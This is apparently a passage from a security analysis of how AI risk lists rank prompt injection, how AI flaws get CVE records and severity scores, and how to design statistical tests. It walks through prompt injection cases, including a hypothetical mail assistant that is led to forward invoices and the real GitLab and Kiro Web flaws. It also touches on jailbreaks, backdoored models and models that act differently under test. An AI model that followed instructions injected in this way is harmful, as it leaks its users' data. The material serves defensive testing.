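A comparison with ordinary software does not help OWASP's case. SQL injection has a dependable remedy, but enough teams neglect it that the flaw still produces a great many CVE records and came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses. Prompt injection has no such remedy, so one would expect it to produce even more records.

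Some of the experts interviewed by ReversingLabs also say the defences are far from successful. Wilson says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than the models are learning to detect them. Pete Pickerill of the software company Liquibase says that every mitigation on the list limits the damage after an injection succeeds. A weaker version of the defence effect is still possible. If a stranger's e-mail fools the mail assistant but the mail server blocks the outgoing invoices, the injection has succeeded but there is no damage to report.

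The count could also be low for several other reasons. Victims may not notice an injection, or may prefer not to publish it. A company that investigates leaked invoices may never find out that its assistant sent them because of instructions in an e-mail. Vulnerability databases also mostly cover flaws in identifiable products, so an injection that works on one company's private assistant may never get an identifier.

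The way OWASP sorted the records may have mattered more. The invoice attack is a prompt injection, a case of excessive agency and a disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier that has to choose one category will tend to pick whatever the record describes, and reports usually describe the harm in more detail than the cause. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, explains that a diagram in the 2026 list arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, entries that make an attack worse in the middle, and the final harms at the centre. One incident can pass through all three rings, so a count that places each incident in a single category could easily leave out how it began.

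MITRE's step-by-step mapping in ATLAS avoids this problem. MITRE found prompt injection among the most common techniques in the OpenClaw cases, though researchers, not criminals, produced those cases.

The 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort also matter, because they may differ from the rest. If the 6,639 sorted records were spread evenly over ten categories, each would have about 664, so the unsorted records could contain an entire category of above-average size. There is no evidence that they do, but a short report that an assistant "behaved strangely after reading a document" would be hard to sort and would quite possibly describe an injection.

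The vote could also be wrong. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions, and voters probably know that. They may have ranked it higher because it is well known, just as the Tay chatbot may have led respondents to the 2020 survey to rank poisoning higher. OWASP could test for this by asking voters how many injections they dealt with themselves in the past year and checking whether those with first-hand experience rank the entry differently.

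Testing the sorting would also take fairly little work. Two people could read a few hundred records and assign each one to as many categories as apply. If prompt injection then rose into the top ten, the low count would mostly be a result of the sorting. If it stayed low, under-reporting and defence would become more plausible explanations.

So far, single-category sorting and missing records seem to explain the low incident count better than successful defence does, although all three may have contributed. Prompt injection may still belong in first place. The best argument for ranking it there is that the flaw exists wherever a model reads text from strangers and opens the way to several of the other harms on the list. That argument does not depend on incident counts, so OWASP could have relied on it without treating the lack of records as good news.

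### Misinformation and failures without an attacker

The opposite happened with misinformation. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list and thinks practitioners have not caught up with how people now use models. A wrong answer used to stay in a chat window, where somebody might notice it. Now it may set off a tool call or end up in a program. According to the 2026 list, this failure happens more often than voters assumed.

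The voters may, however, have known how often models are wrong and still put misinformation near the bottom because they believe a security list should rank attacks. Mend.io points out that many of the recorded failures involved no attacker, and that security practitioners are used to thinking about risks that involve one. In that case, the ranking differs from the data because of a disagreement about what belongs on the list, which more incident data would not settle.

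Mend.io also concludes that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker. The comparison does not support this, because it covers only how often failures occur, not what they cost. A thousand invented facts that users spotted immediately could do much less harm than ten thefts of customer data.

Vulnerability databases usually list flaws that somebody found, whether or not an attacker ever used them, while databases of AI harms list events that happened. Misinformation records presumably come mostly from the harm databases, since a model's wrong answer is rarely a flaw in a particular version of a product. The rank of misinformation therefore depends partly on how many records each database contributed. It also depends on what gets noticed, since the press can report on a lawyer who cites invented court cases but not on a poisoned model that nobody has detected.

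Unlike the test results behind OWASP's web Top 10, the incident records for language models contain only failures, so they do not show how many systems had no such problem. If misinformation appears in the records five times as often as poisoning, it may be five times as likely in a given system, or there may be many more systems where a model can give a wrong answer than where an outsider can reach the training data.

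### The CWE Top 25

MITRE ranks weaknesses in ordinary software without a vote. Its Top 25 covers a small part of the weaknesses that MITRE lists in CWE, and a formula based on CVE records decides the order. MITRE counts how many recent records name each type of weakness and averages their CVSS severity scores. It then rescales both figures to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

frequency = (count for this type − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

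severity = (average CVSS for this type − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

score = frequency × severity × 100

Multiplying scores can produce a different ranking from OWASP's weighted sum. If the vote and incident scores in the earlier example were multiplied, A would get 0, B 0.3 and C 0.1. A would fall from first place to last because a zero in either score makes the product zero. A weakness that rarely appears in the CVE records therefore has almost no chance of ranking high, however serious it is.

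*Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, a 2020 paper by Carlos Galhardo and colleagues at NIST, found that frequency almost entirely determined the ranking, although the formula appears to treat frequency and severity equally. This happens because a few types of weakness have thousands of records and most have very few, so nearly all the frequencies are close to 0 after rescaling. One type can easily be fifty times as frequent as another, but their average severities are much closer together.

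Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the frequency twice before rescaling it, which spreads the values more evenly. In another invented example, type X is the most common, with 5,000 records and a rescaled severity of 0.5. Type Y has 500 records and a rescaled severity of 0.9, and the rarest type has ten records.

| | Frequency, original | Score, original | Frequency, double logarithm | Score, double logarithm |
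|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Y | 0.10 | 9 | 0.76 | 68 |

Under the original formula, Y could not rank above X even with the highest possible severity, because its score would be only about 10. With the correction, Y ranks first.

Whether the original formula is wrong depends on what the list is for. A ranking by frequency suits a company that wants to prevent as many flaws as possible. But MITRE calls the entries the "most dangerous" weaknesses, and a reader would expect danger to include how much harm a flaw can do.

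MITRE kept the formula for the 2025 edition but changed what it counts. It had previously mapped the weakness named in each record to a simplified list of about 130 types, but in 2025 it used the types as recorded. For example, a heap-based buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a certain kind of memory block, had counted towards a broader type called out-of-bounds write. In 2025, heap-based overflow had its own place on the list, and out-of-bounds write fell from second to fifth. At least part of that fall came from the change in counting, so it doesn't necessarily show that programmers had become more careful with memory.

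For testers of machine-learning systems, the Top 25 is useful only for the software around the model. The 2025 list includes nine of the 13 general flaws in CWE's AI view, such as path traversal and deserialization of untrusted data, but none of the four AI-specific weaknesses. Those four had little chance of making the list because its formula depends heavily on the number of CVE records, and flaws in a model's behaviour often receive no record.

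### Planning a test with a ranked list

Suppose the employer with the mail assistant has money for two days of testing and orders a test of "the top five". Improper Output Handling is in the top five of the 2025 list but not of the 2026 list. Because of a vote about language models in general, the test would leave out the image link, through which an injected instruction could get customer data out of the company.

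No entry is the right one to fix first in every system. Defenders would do better to start with the harm their employer is least able to withstand. In Eric's reading of the OWASP diagram, an attack moves from the outer ring to the centre, but a defender should start at the centre by deciding which harms must not happen, then work outwards.

For the mail assistant, the worst harm might be that confidential invoices reach a stranger. The tester then asks how they could get out. The assistant could e-mail them, which falls under Excessive Agency (third), or put the data in an image link, which falls under Improper Output Handling (tenth). An attacker could cause either, most obviously by sending a malicious e-mail, which falls under Prompt Injection (first). A single test of this route covers all three entries. The tester can skip Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concern the databases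 that some systems search for relevant text, if the assistant has no such database.

The rank is still useful when two entries seem equally relevant and there is time to test only one, in which case the tester may as well choose the higher. A tester who skips a highly ranked entry should also be able to explain why. For example, there is good reason to spend little time on Excessive Agency if the assistant cannot call any tools. If the tester skipped the entry because time ran out, the buyer has an incomplete test.

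Testers should not use the OWASP numbers to grade their findings. An injection that makes the mail assistant answer in rhyme belongs under LLM01, and an output flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a worker's computer belongs under LLM10. The second is far more serious, but a report sorted by OWASP number would list it last.

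## Can a flaw in a model get an identifier and a severity score?

Flaws in trained models can get CVE identifiers, but few do. Most AI-related identifiers go to the software around a model, partly because the rules suit software better and partly because suppliers such as OpenAI exclude the behaviour of their models. Scoring is also difficult because the usual formula has no way to represent an attack that works only some of the time.

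### What a CVE record needs

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and they must not base that decision solely on the type of technology, including AI.

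The product's supplier usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme decides whether to assign one.

Under these rules, a flaw in the bank's fraud classifier would normally get no identifier, however severe, because assigners should not give identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A flaw in the mail assistant could get one, even though the assistant runs only on the supplier's servers. Its record would carry a tag for hosted services.

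### Where a trained model fits badly

Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes the mail assistant forward invoices, and the same sentence works on four other suppliers' assistants. It is unclear whether this is one vulnerability or five. Products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, but the five models may have no identifiable code in common.

Another of the CVE Program's rules covers products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality of something else. If that functionality can be used securely, each product that doesn't do so gets its own identifier. If it can't, all the products must share one. The number of identifiers for prompt injection therefore depends on whether a language model can safely be allowed to read strangers' text, which experts disagree about. When assigners are unsure, they should give each product its own identifier, and in practice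 they do. This treats the application's developer as at fault, which is fair if the assistant had permissions it did not need, but less fair if customers bought it to read mail from strangers.

A model can also produce different outputs from the same prompt. The cause may lie in the model's weights, the documents it retrieves, the way it calls tools or the hosting set-up, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. If the malicious sentence works in three attempts out of a hundred, a supplier who tries it ten times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it work, and may well close the report. The CVE rules call for "reasonable evidence" and set no success rate.

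Jonathan Spring and three colleagues had already considered these difficulties in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020), a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms and trained models received CVE identifiers. They thought the main benefit would be communication, because the researchers who knew about the flaws had no clear way to reach the people who ran the systems.

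Spring also helped to organise a workshop in July 2022 for security staff, researchers, lawyers and officials. The workshop report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), describes several ways in which flaws in AI differ from those in ordinary software. They arise from an interaction between the training data and the algorithm that is hard to predict before training ends. Patching a flaw may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work and may not be feasible. Some flaws are also short-lived. The bank retrains its classifier every month, so a record of a flaw found in July could describe a model that no longer exists in August, and nobody would know whether the new model had inherited the flaw.

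It is often unclear what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses make them harder for a face recognition system to identify. That person may be an attacker or may just be outdoors on a sunny day.

Most participants nevertheless wanted to extend existing security processes to AI rather than build new ones. The report recommends that practitioners experiment with this, that organisations share information about attacks, and that US agencies clarify how AI fits into their security rules. It also recommends that governments provide test beds or enable audits instead of only writing standards. The participants saw no need to change anti-hacking laws. They expected that developers who could not fully repair a model would often leave it online and try to limit the damage. If so, a public record is arguably more useful for a model than for ordinary software,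 because customers cannot rely on an update to fix the flaw.

### Does the flaw belong to the model or to the application?

Members of the CVE Program's AI working group disagreed at first about which cases should get an identifier. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) noted "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of them on the question. According to the CVE Board (2025), the group's guidance went online on 18 February, with input from its counterpart at CWE. MITRE lists the guidance as "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities". The guidance evidently did not settle the matter, because in October the group brought a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025) and asked for comments on the criteria for assigning identifiers. The draft covers problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise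 in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument for this position. It proposes testing whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. According to NVIDIA, extraction, membership inference and evasion fail both tests. Any model that outsiders can query without limits is open to such attacks, so a record would only repeat what is already known. The post compares these attacks to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes on unchecked queries.

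This argument is convincing for membership inference. A record stating that a model reveals something about its training data would apply to nearly every model, and nobody could act on it. But models differ in how vulnerable they are to a given attack, and customers can use that information when choosing one. In November 2026 Amazon published CVE-2026-136267, a flaw in its hosted programming tool Kiro Web. According to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, crafted content could run commands in a customer's environment if the agent repeated it back to the user. The record describes the problem as arising with specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and MiniMax M2.5. Amazon assigned the identifier to the application, as NVIDIA recommends, but a customer would still want to know which models made the attack possible.

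NVIDIA names one possible exception, which is deliberately backdoored models. The poisoned weights are a specific file, so a bank that had downloaded it could look it up and delete it. The CVE rules similarly allow identifiers for products that someone has modified to be malicious.

Jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, usually don't count as vulnerabilities under the rules. Assigners should not treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Guardrails therefore fit the rules' description of an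 inherently imperfect technique.

OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) explicitly excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and directs reports about them to other channels. OpenAI also generally assigns no identifier to problems on its own servers. Amazon, however, assigned one to a flaw in Kiro Web that it fixed without customers having to do anything. The same flaw in a hosted assistant could therefore get a record or not, depending on the supplier's policy.

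*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. It also found that vendors updated their policies after the risks had appeared in research papers and real incidents.

### The GitLab flaw, from report to record

Programmers use GitLab to store code and discuss problems in threads called issues, some of which are private. A researcher known as joaxcar found that prompt injection could extract the contents of a private issue, and reported this through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays for such findings. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the credit to joaxcar for reporting the flaw.

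GitLab assigns its own CVE identifiers. It reserved CVE-2024-3303 on 4 April 2024 and published the record on 13 February 2025, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025). The record now lists the weakness type CWE-1427, which did not exist when GitLab reserved the identifier. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 to MITRE in June 2024.

MITRE's *CVE-2024-3303*, the official record of this prompt injection, looks like any other CVE record. It lists the product and three ranges of affected versions, which end at 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so customers can check their installed version and update. GitLab could release a fix because it could change the application around the model. The record does not show that the model itself became better at resisting injected instructions.

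The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds its own scores and labels to CVE records. A copy of the history of CVE-2024-3303 (yack.one, *CVE-2024-3303*) shows that NVD staff added the label "NVD-CWE-noinfo" in August 2025, meaning they had too little information to choose a weakness type. The record's description contains the words "prompt injection", but anyone who counts prompt injections by the NVD's labels will miss it.

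### What 32 records can tell anyone

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 records with CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL listed 32 by early December. The CVE catalogue already held about 327,000 records in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), so fewer than one in 10,000 has the CWE-1427 label.

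Even among these 32 records, at least one is probably a mistake. A December record for IBM i, an operating system for business computers, describes a program that calls a code library without specifying where to find it, and nothing in the description involves a language model. Others are clearly prompt injections, and some are serious. In the program MoviePilot, for example, malicious text in a web page could make the assistant run commands on the computer.

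The label also excludes some cases by design. According to the notes on CWE-1427, a different type may fit better if the product took text from a source it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The stranger's e-mail to the mail assistant is an indirect injection, so a careful analyst might file it under another type.

Broader counts of AI-related CVEs vary widely. Fluency Security (2025) found four in 2024, all of them prompt injections, and 13 by the time it wrote in 2025. Cynet's *How AI Is Changing CVE Management* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at more than 2,100. Most of the gap probably comes from what each company counts as AI-related. One total might include an ordinary bug in a program that loads models, while the other leaves it out. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) tries to separate ordinary bugs from AI flaws by using AI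 agents to sort records into non-AI flaws, AI supply chain flaws and adversarial attacks on AI.

Better sorting alone would therefore not fix the incident counts in OWASP's ranking, because some flaws, such as those on OpenAI's servers, generally have no CVE record to sort. The rise from 19 to 32 is also hard to interpret, because it may only mean that more assigners have learned to use a two-year-old label.

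### Scoring the invoice attack

Microsoft engineers use a reference called a "bug bar" to decide which incoming security reports deserve attention. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to it for machine learning. The supplement describes nine threats, including poisoning, model stealing and membership inference, with examples. In one example, trolls use certain words until an AI system learns to ban them, which shuts out legitimate users whose names contain those words. The supplement has no numerical scores and no entry for prompt injection. It now refers readers to a later Microsoft document, the *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which defines severity levels for common types of AI vulnerability.

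CVSS does produce a number. Suppose a stranger's e-mail contains hidden instructions, the worker asks the mail assistant for a summary, and the assistant forwards confidential invoices to the stranger. In version 3.1, each choice the scorer makes stands for a fixed value. The attack comes over the network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and requires the worker to do something (0.62):

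exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The harm to confidentiality is high (0.56). Sending a message in the worker's name counts as low harm to integrity (0.22), and availability does not suffer:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22)) = 4.22

CVSS rounds the sum up to 7.1, which is "high". Two small changes to the story move the score a long way:

| Version of the attack | Complexity | Worker has to act | Score |
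|---|---|---|---|
| The e-mail works reliably | Low | Yes | 7.1 |
| The e-mail works one time in thirty | High | Yes | 5.9 |
| The assistant reads new mail unprompted | Low | No | 8.2 |

The high complexity rating in the middle row is debatable. High complexity means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the model's randomness is such a condition. But the stranger can send thirty e-mails, so another scorer could reasonably keep the complexity low. CVSS has no field for a success rate.

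GitLab and the NVD disagreed in a similar way when they scored the GitLab flaw. GitLab chose high attack complexity and high harm to integrity, which gives 6.4. The NVD chose low complexity and no harm to integrity, which gives 5.7, according to yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025). The scores are close only because the two disagreements partly cancel out. The other two combinations of these choices would give 4.8 and 7.3. The public description mentions only reading a private issue, which fits the NVD's integrity rating better, though GitLab had the full report.

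The version of CVSS matters too. Amazon scored two of its own flaws under both 3.1 and 4.0:

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro Web | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt bypasses the request for human consent | 8.1 | 9.2 |

The order of the two flaws reverses between versions 3.1 and 4.0. Version 4.0 has a separate field for conditions that must already exist in the target, and it distinguishes active user involvement from normal use of the product. Amazon recorded a pre-existing condition for both flaws in 4.0, but in 3.1 it rated only the Strands flaw as high complexity. The Kiro Web attack also needs active user involvement, which lowers its score in 4.0.

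### Schemes made for AI

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scheme for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber reproduces its four criteria. Applied to the version of the invoice attack that works reliably, they might give this:

| Criterion | What it measures | Invoice attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond what existing tools allow | Low: forwarding mail takes no expertise |
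| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works for | Medium: it could also send false messages |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and how few attempts it takes | High |
| Discoverability | How easily others can obtain the technique | High: similar examples are public |

CVSS and Anthropic's scheme differ most in how they treat what the assistant can do. If the employer removes the assistant's permission to send mail and there is no other way to get data out, the attacker can only falsify the summary. The CVSS score then falls from 7.1 to 4.3, while three of the four answers in the table stay the same. A prompt that gets a chatbot to write a dangerous new cyberattack has a high capability gain but may score zero on CVSS, because it does no harm to the chatbot or its data. An employer choosing what to repair therefore needs a CVSS score, while a supplier worried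 about misuse of its model needs Anthropic's scheme.

This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which designed the criteria for jailbreaks, not injected e-mails. But Resilient Cyber raises the same objection about jailbreaks. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot, and the criteria do not account for this.

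OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) has a broader scope that includes poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents, and it begins with the risks of AI agents. By mid-2026 it had reached version 0.8 and had an interactive calculator. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic's scheme belongs in AIVSS, but the newsletter's writer is a founding member of AIVSS. There is still good reason to prefer a neutral body, because suppliers would otherwise write the rules for grading their own models.

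CISA has moved away from using severity scores to set repair deadlines for US federal agencies. It now uses a decision method called SSVC, which considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack and how much control the attacker would gain. For the GitLab flaw, CISA reported no known exploitation, judged that the attack could not be automated and rated the technical impact as total. The same criteria apply whether a flaw affects a language model or a database, which may be an advantage while there is no agreed way to score AI flaws.

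### Databases for what CVE leaves out

One response to the gaps is a separate catalogue. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global AI vulnerability database with records describing the model, the data and the deployment. It also suggests severity scores that change over time, which would suit a classifier that the bank retrains every month. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a volunteer project, already accepts a wider range of problems than CVE, including bias and poor performance. A separate catalogue can record a jailbreak or a membership inference attack without anyone having to decide whether it meets CVE's definition. But security teams' tools look for CVE numbers, so an entry elsewhere is much less likely to reach the people who run the affected system.

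The main catalogue, the NVD, is under strain. According to Cynet, submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. In 2026 NIST changed which NVD records it enriches with scores, weakness types and product details. For the other records, buyers may have only the score from whoever assigned the identifier, often the supplier. In the GitLab case, a second opinion was the only public sign that the supplier's view of the flaw could be disputed.

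## How is a list entry turned into a test?

An entry such as "Prompt Injection" names a risk but doesn't specify who is attacking, how much of the system to include, which inputs to try and how often, what counts as a successful attack, or how many successful attacks the owner will accept. The tester has to decide all of this before the first run, because someone who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.

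OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide that the organisation keeps updating, has procedures for evasion and for prompt injection but gives no trial numbers or pass marks. The figures in these two designs are therefore only illustrations:

| Decision | Evasion of the fraud classifier | Prompt injection in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A thief with stolen card details, who sees only approvals and refusals | A stranger who knows the worker's address and sees no replies |
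| System boundary | The classifier, the rule that blocks cards, and staff review | The mail filter, the assistant, its permissions and the mail server |
| Test cases | Ways of spending, each tried on randomly chosen accounts | New e-mails, each paired with an ordinary request from the worker |
| Trials | 300 accounts for each way of spending | 300 e-mails |
| Success | The bank approves at least €500 within 24 hours | The assistant carries out a prohibited action |
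| Pass mark | The method works on no more than 5% of accounts | No successes |

### A thief with a stolen card

The tester starts with the features of a payment and asks which of them a thief controls.

| Feature | Can the thief change it? | Limit in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | One to five payments, at least €500 in total |
| Merchant | Yes | Shops whose goods are easy to resell |
| Time | Yes | Any time in the 24 hours before the cardholder is likely to notice |
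| Place | Partly | Online, or within a day's travel |
| Age of the account | No | Unchanged |

This test limits the attacker to five payments and 24 hours, whereas a research paper would set ε, the largest allowed change to the input. OWASP accepts both rules like these and mathematical distances, provided they reflect what an attacker could really do.

The bank's own defences set the query limit. If the bank blocks a card after the third refusal, each trial ends there. A thief learns very little from one card, but with ten cards can collect thirty refusals and learn from them. The tester can copy this by practising on ten accounts and then measuring the final method, unchanged, on 300 others. Without that separation, the tester would be adjusting the attack to the same accounts used to measure it.

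Test payments should go through a copy of the whole payment system. If the tester calls the model directly, the card block never triggers, and the attack can use thousands of queries, which no thief could make. OWASP's procedure checks both whether a bad input exists and whether the system can limit or stop the search for one.

OWASP describes four ways to search for a feasible input with unacceptable consequences. The tester can use the model's parameters, use only its outputs, attack a substitute model and check whether the attack also works on the real one, or try changes that common sense suggests. A tester may skip the first if no realistic attacker could get the parameters, and may stop once any search succeeds. For the bank, it makes sense to start with the common-sense changes, since splitting a purchase requires no machine learning.

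Testers can easily underestimate the risk from a substitute model. OWASP gives the example of a private model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester first searched for harmful inputs using only the model's answers and found none. But the relevant attackers included a machine-learning expert with several days available, so the tester trained a substitute on a database of horse pictures. Some inputs that fooled the substitute also fooled the original, one of them harmfully, so the system failed the test. A gang that had bought leaked payment records could use them to try the same kind of attack against the bank.

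Under OWASP's rule, a system fails if one feasible input has unacceptable consequences. This rule suits a face scanner that guards an armoury. A bank already loses some money to fraud and can tolerate one more fraudulent payment, so a limit on the attack success rate is more sensible for its fraud classifier. The tester should also send legitimate payments, because a classifier that rejects every payment would pass the evasion test.

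### A stranger with an e-mail address

Before testing the mail assistant, the tester and the employer agree on a list of prohibited actions:

- sending a message or file outside the company when the worker did not ask for it
- loading a web address that contains data from the mailbox
- changing the rules that forward incoming mail

A trial counts as a success only if the mail server or network logs show one of these actions. The attack has failed if the assistant repeats the stranger's instruction in its summary, or says it will forward the invoices but doesn't. It has also failed if the assistant tries to send them and the mail server blocks the attempt, but the tester should report these cases separately because someone may later relax the server's rule.

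OWASP recommends pairing every test input with a way to detect success, and gives two examples. In the first, the tester asks for John's phone number and looks for any series of digits in the answer. This check would count an order number or a made-up phone number as a leak. In the second, a support ticket contains hidden text asking for a database password, and the tester checks whether the system called the tool that retrieves the password and then took any action that sends data out. The second check provides much better evidence because it is based on what the system did.

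OWASP suggests building test cases by collecting published attacks, checking that they cover the known strategies, adapting them to the system and adding variations such as synonyms or a different encoding. The tester can lay the cases out as a grid so that they aren't all rewordings of one idea. The rows could be five places where a stranger's text might reach the assistant, such as the body of an e-mail, an attachment or a calendar invitation. The columns could be four kinds of request the worker might make, such as a summary or a draft reply. Using 15 different e-mails for each of the 20 combinations gives 300 trials.

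The e-mails should arrive the way real mail does, so that the company's filters can stop them. The mailbox contains invented invoices, and the outside address belongs to the tester. After each trial, the tester restores the mailbox and the assistant's memory, because otherwise one early success could cause several later ones.

These 300 trials cover single e-mails only. OWASP warns that a system's resistance to one message does not predict how it will behave over a long session, so attacks that build up over many messages need their own trials. It also recommends testing permissions without the model, by sending forbidden commands straight to the part of the system that enforces access. If the mail server refuses every message to a new address until the worker confirms it, a handful of trials will show that the rule works. No number of failed e-mails can show that the model will ignore the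 next one. (The worker may of course click "confirm" without reading, which is worth a test as well.)

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of success and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

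For 100 trials, the bound is 2.95%. If the true success rate were 3%, a tester would see no successes in 100 trials slightly less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

The same reasoning works when some attacks succeed, although the formula is longer:

| Trials | Successes | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
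| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |

If the bank wants to be 95% confident that a way of spending works on no more than 5% of accounts, it can accept at most eight successes in 300 trials. If it only compared the observed rate with 5%, it would accept up to 15.

If each e-mail has a 1% chance of succeeding against the mail assistant, a stranger who sends 100 has a 63% chance that at least one works. To keep that chance at 5%, the success rate per e-mail would have to be about 0.05%, and a tester would need roughly 5,800 trials without a success to show that it is that low. A computer can run that many overnight, but nobody can easily write 5,800 e-mails that really differ. The pass mark must therefore reflect how often an attacker can try and how bad one success would be. OWASP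 likewise advises against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they were rare in testing.

All these bounds assume independent trials, an assumption that repeated tests can easily violate. Running 20 e-mails five times each gives 100 results. But if each e-mail either always works or never works, the tester learns no more than from 20 trials, and the bound is 13.9% instead of 3%. Repeats are still worth running because they can reveal an e-mail that works only occasionally.

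Hand-picked test cases cause a deeper problem, because a bound of this kind applies only to the set from which the tester drew cases at random. The bank can draw 300 accounts from a list of all its customers' accounts, so the result holds for all of them, as long as the thief spends the money in the way the tester tried. No such list exists for malicious e-mails, so the tester uses published examples and whatever comes to mind. The supplier may have trained the model on the same examples. A skilled tester might instead choose unusually difficult cases, which would make the assistant look worse than it is against ordinary attackers. A real attacker does not choose at random either, but keeps trying until something works and then uses that.

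So "no successes in 300 trials" supports the 1% figure only for e-mails like those in the test. The result is more informative if the tester describes how the e-mails were written, draws them at random from a much larger pool, and gives someone a few days to attack the assistant freely.

### What OWASP's longer documents add to the Top 10s

OWASP now publishes two documents that go further than its short lists. One is the AI Testing Guide, which OWASP (2025) describes as a set of repeatable test cases. Version 1 came out on 26 November 2025. The guide's file list contains 32 tests, of which 14 concern the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. The guide has separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection, which share one entry in the LLM list. The indirect test is AITG-APP-02, "Testing for Indirect Prompt Injection".

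Unlike any single Top 10, OWASP's guide would suit both the bank and the employer with the mail assistant, because it also has tests for evasion and membership inference. But the guide covers trustworthiness in general, and its 32 tests include ones for bias, over-reliance on AI and explainability. A buyer who wants a security test should name the individual tests in the contract.

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a list of requirements modelled on the ASVS for ordinary applications. According to OWASP, the current stable version, 1.0, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and work on version 1.01 has begun. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can check this and answer yes or no, which is hardly possible for a list entry such as "Excessive Agency". Each requirement also has a level. Level 1 is for every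 AI system, level 2 for those that handle personal data or deal with customers, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar targets.

The choice of level can determine how hard the test is. At level 1, what seems to be a pre-1.0 draft of OWASP's *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* requires tests of high-risk models against known attack techniques. Adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence, appear only at level 3. If the final version kept this arrangement, a bank that stopped at level 2 could meet the robustness requirements using only published attacks.

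Two other requirements in the draft would improve the designs above. Level 2 requires measuring how much fraud a classifier misses in each meaningful group of inputs. A spending pattern that evades the classifier on 3% of all accounts might evade it on 20% of accounts whose owners travel a lot. Level 3 requires checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, so the mail assistant's test mailbox should be filled with believable mail. The draft refers in several places to a "defined threshold" without giving a figure, so a company would have to set its own pass mark and could set a generous one.

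### How the testing tools are organised

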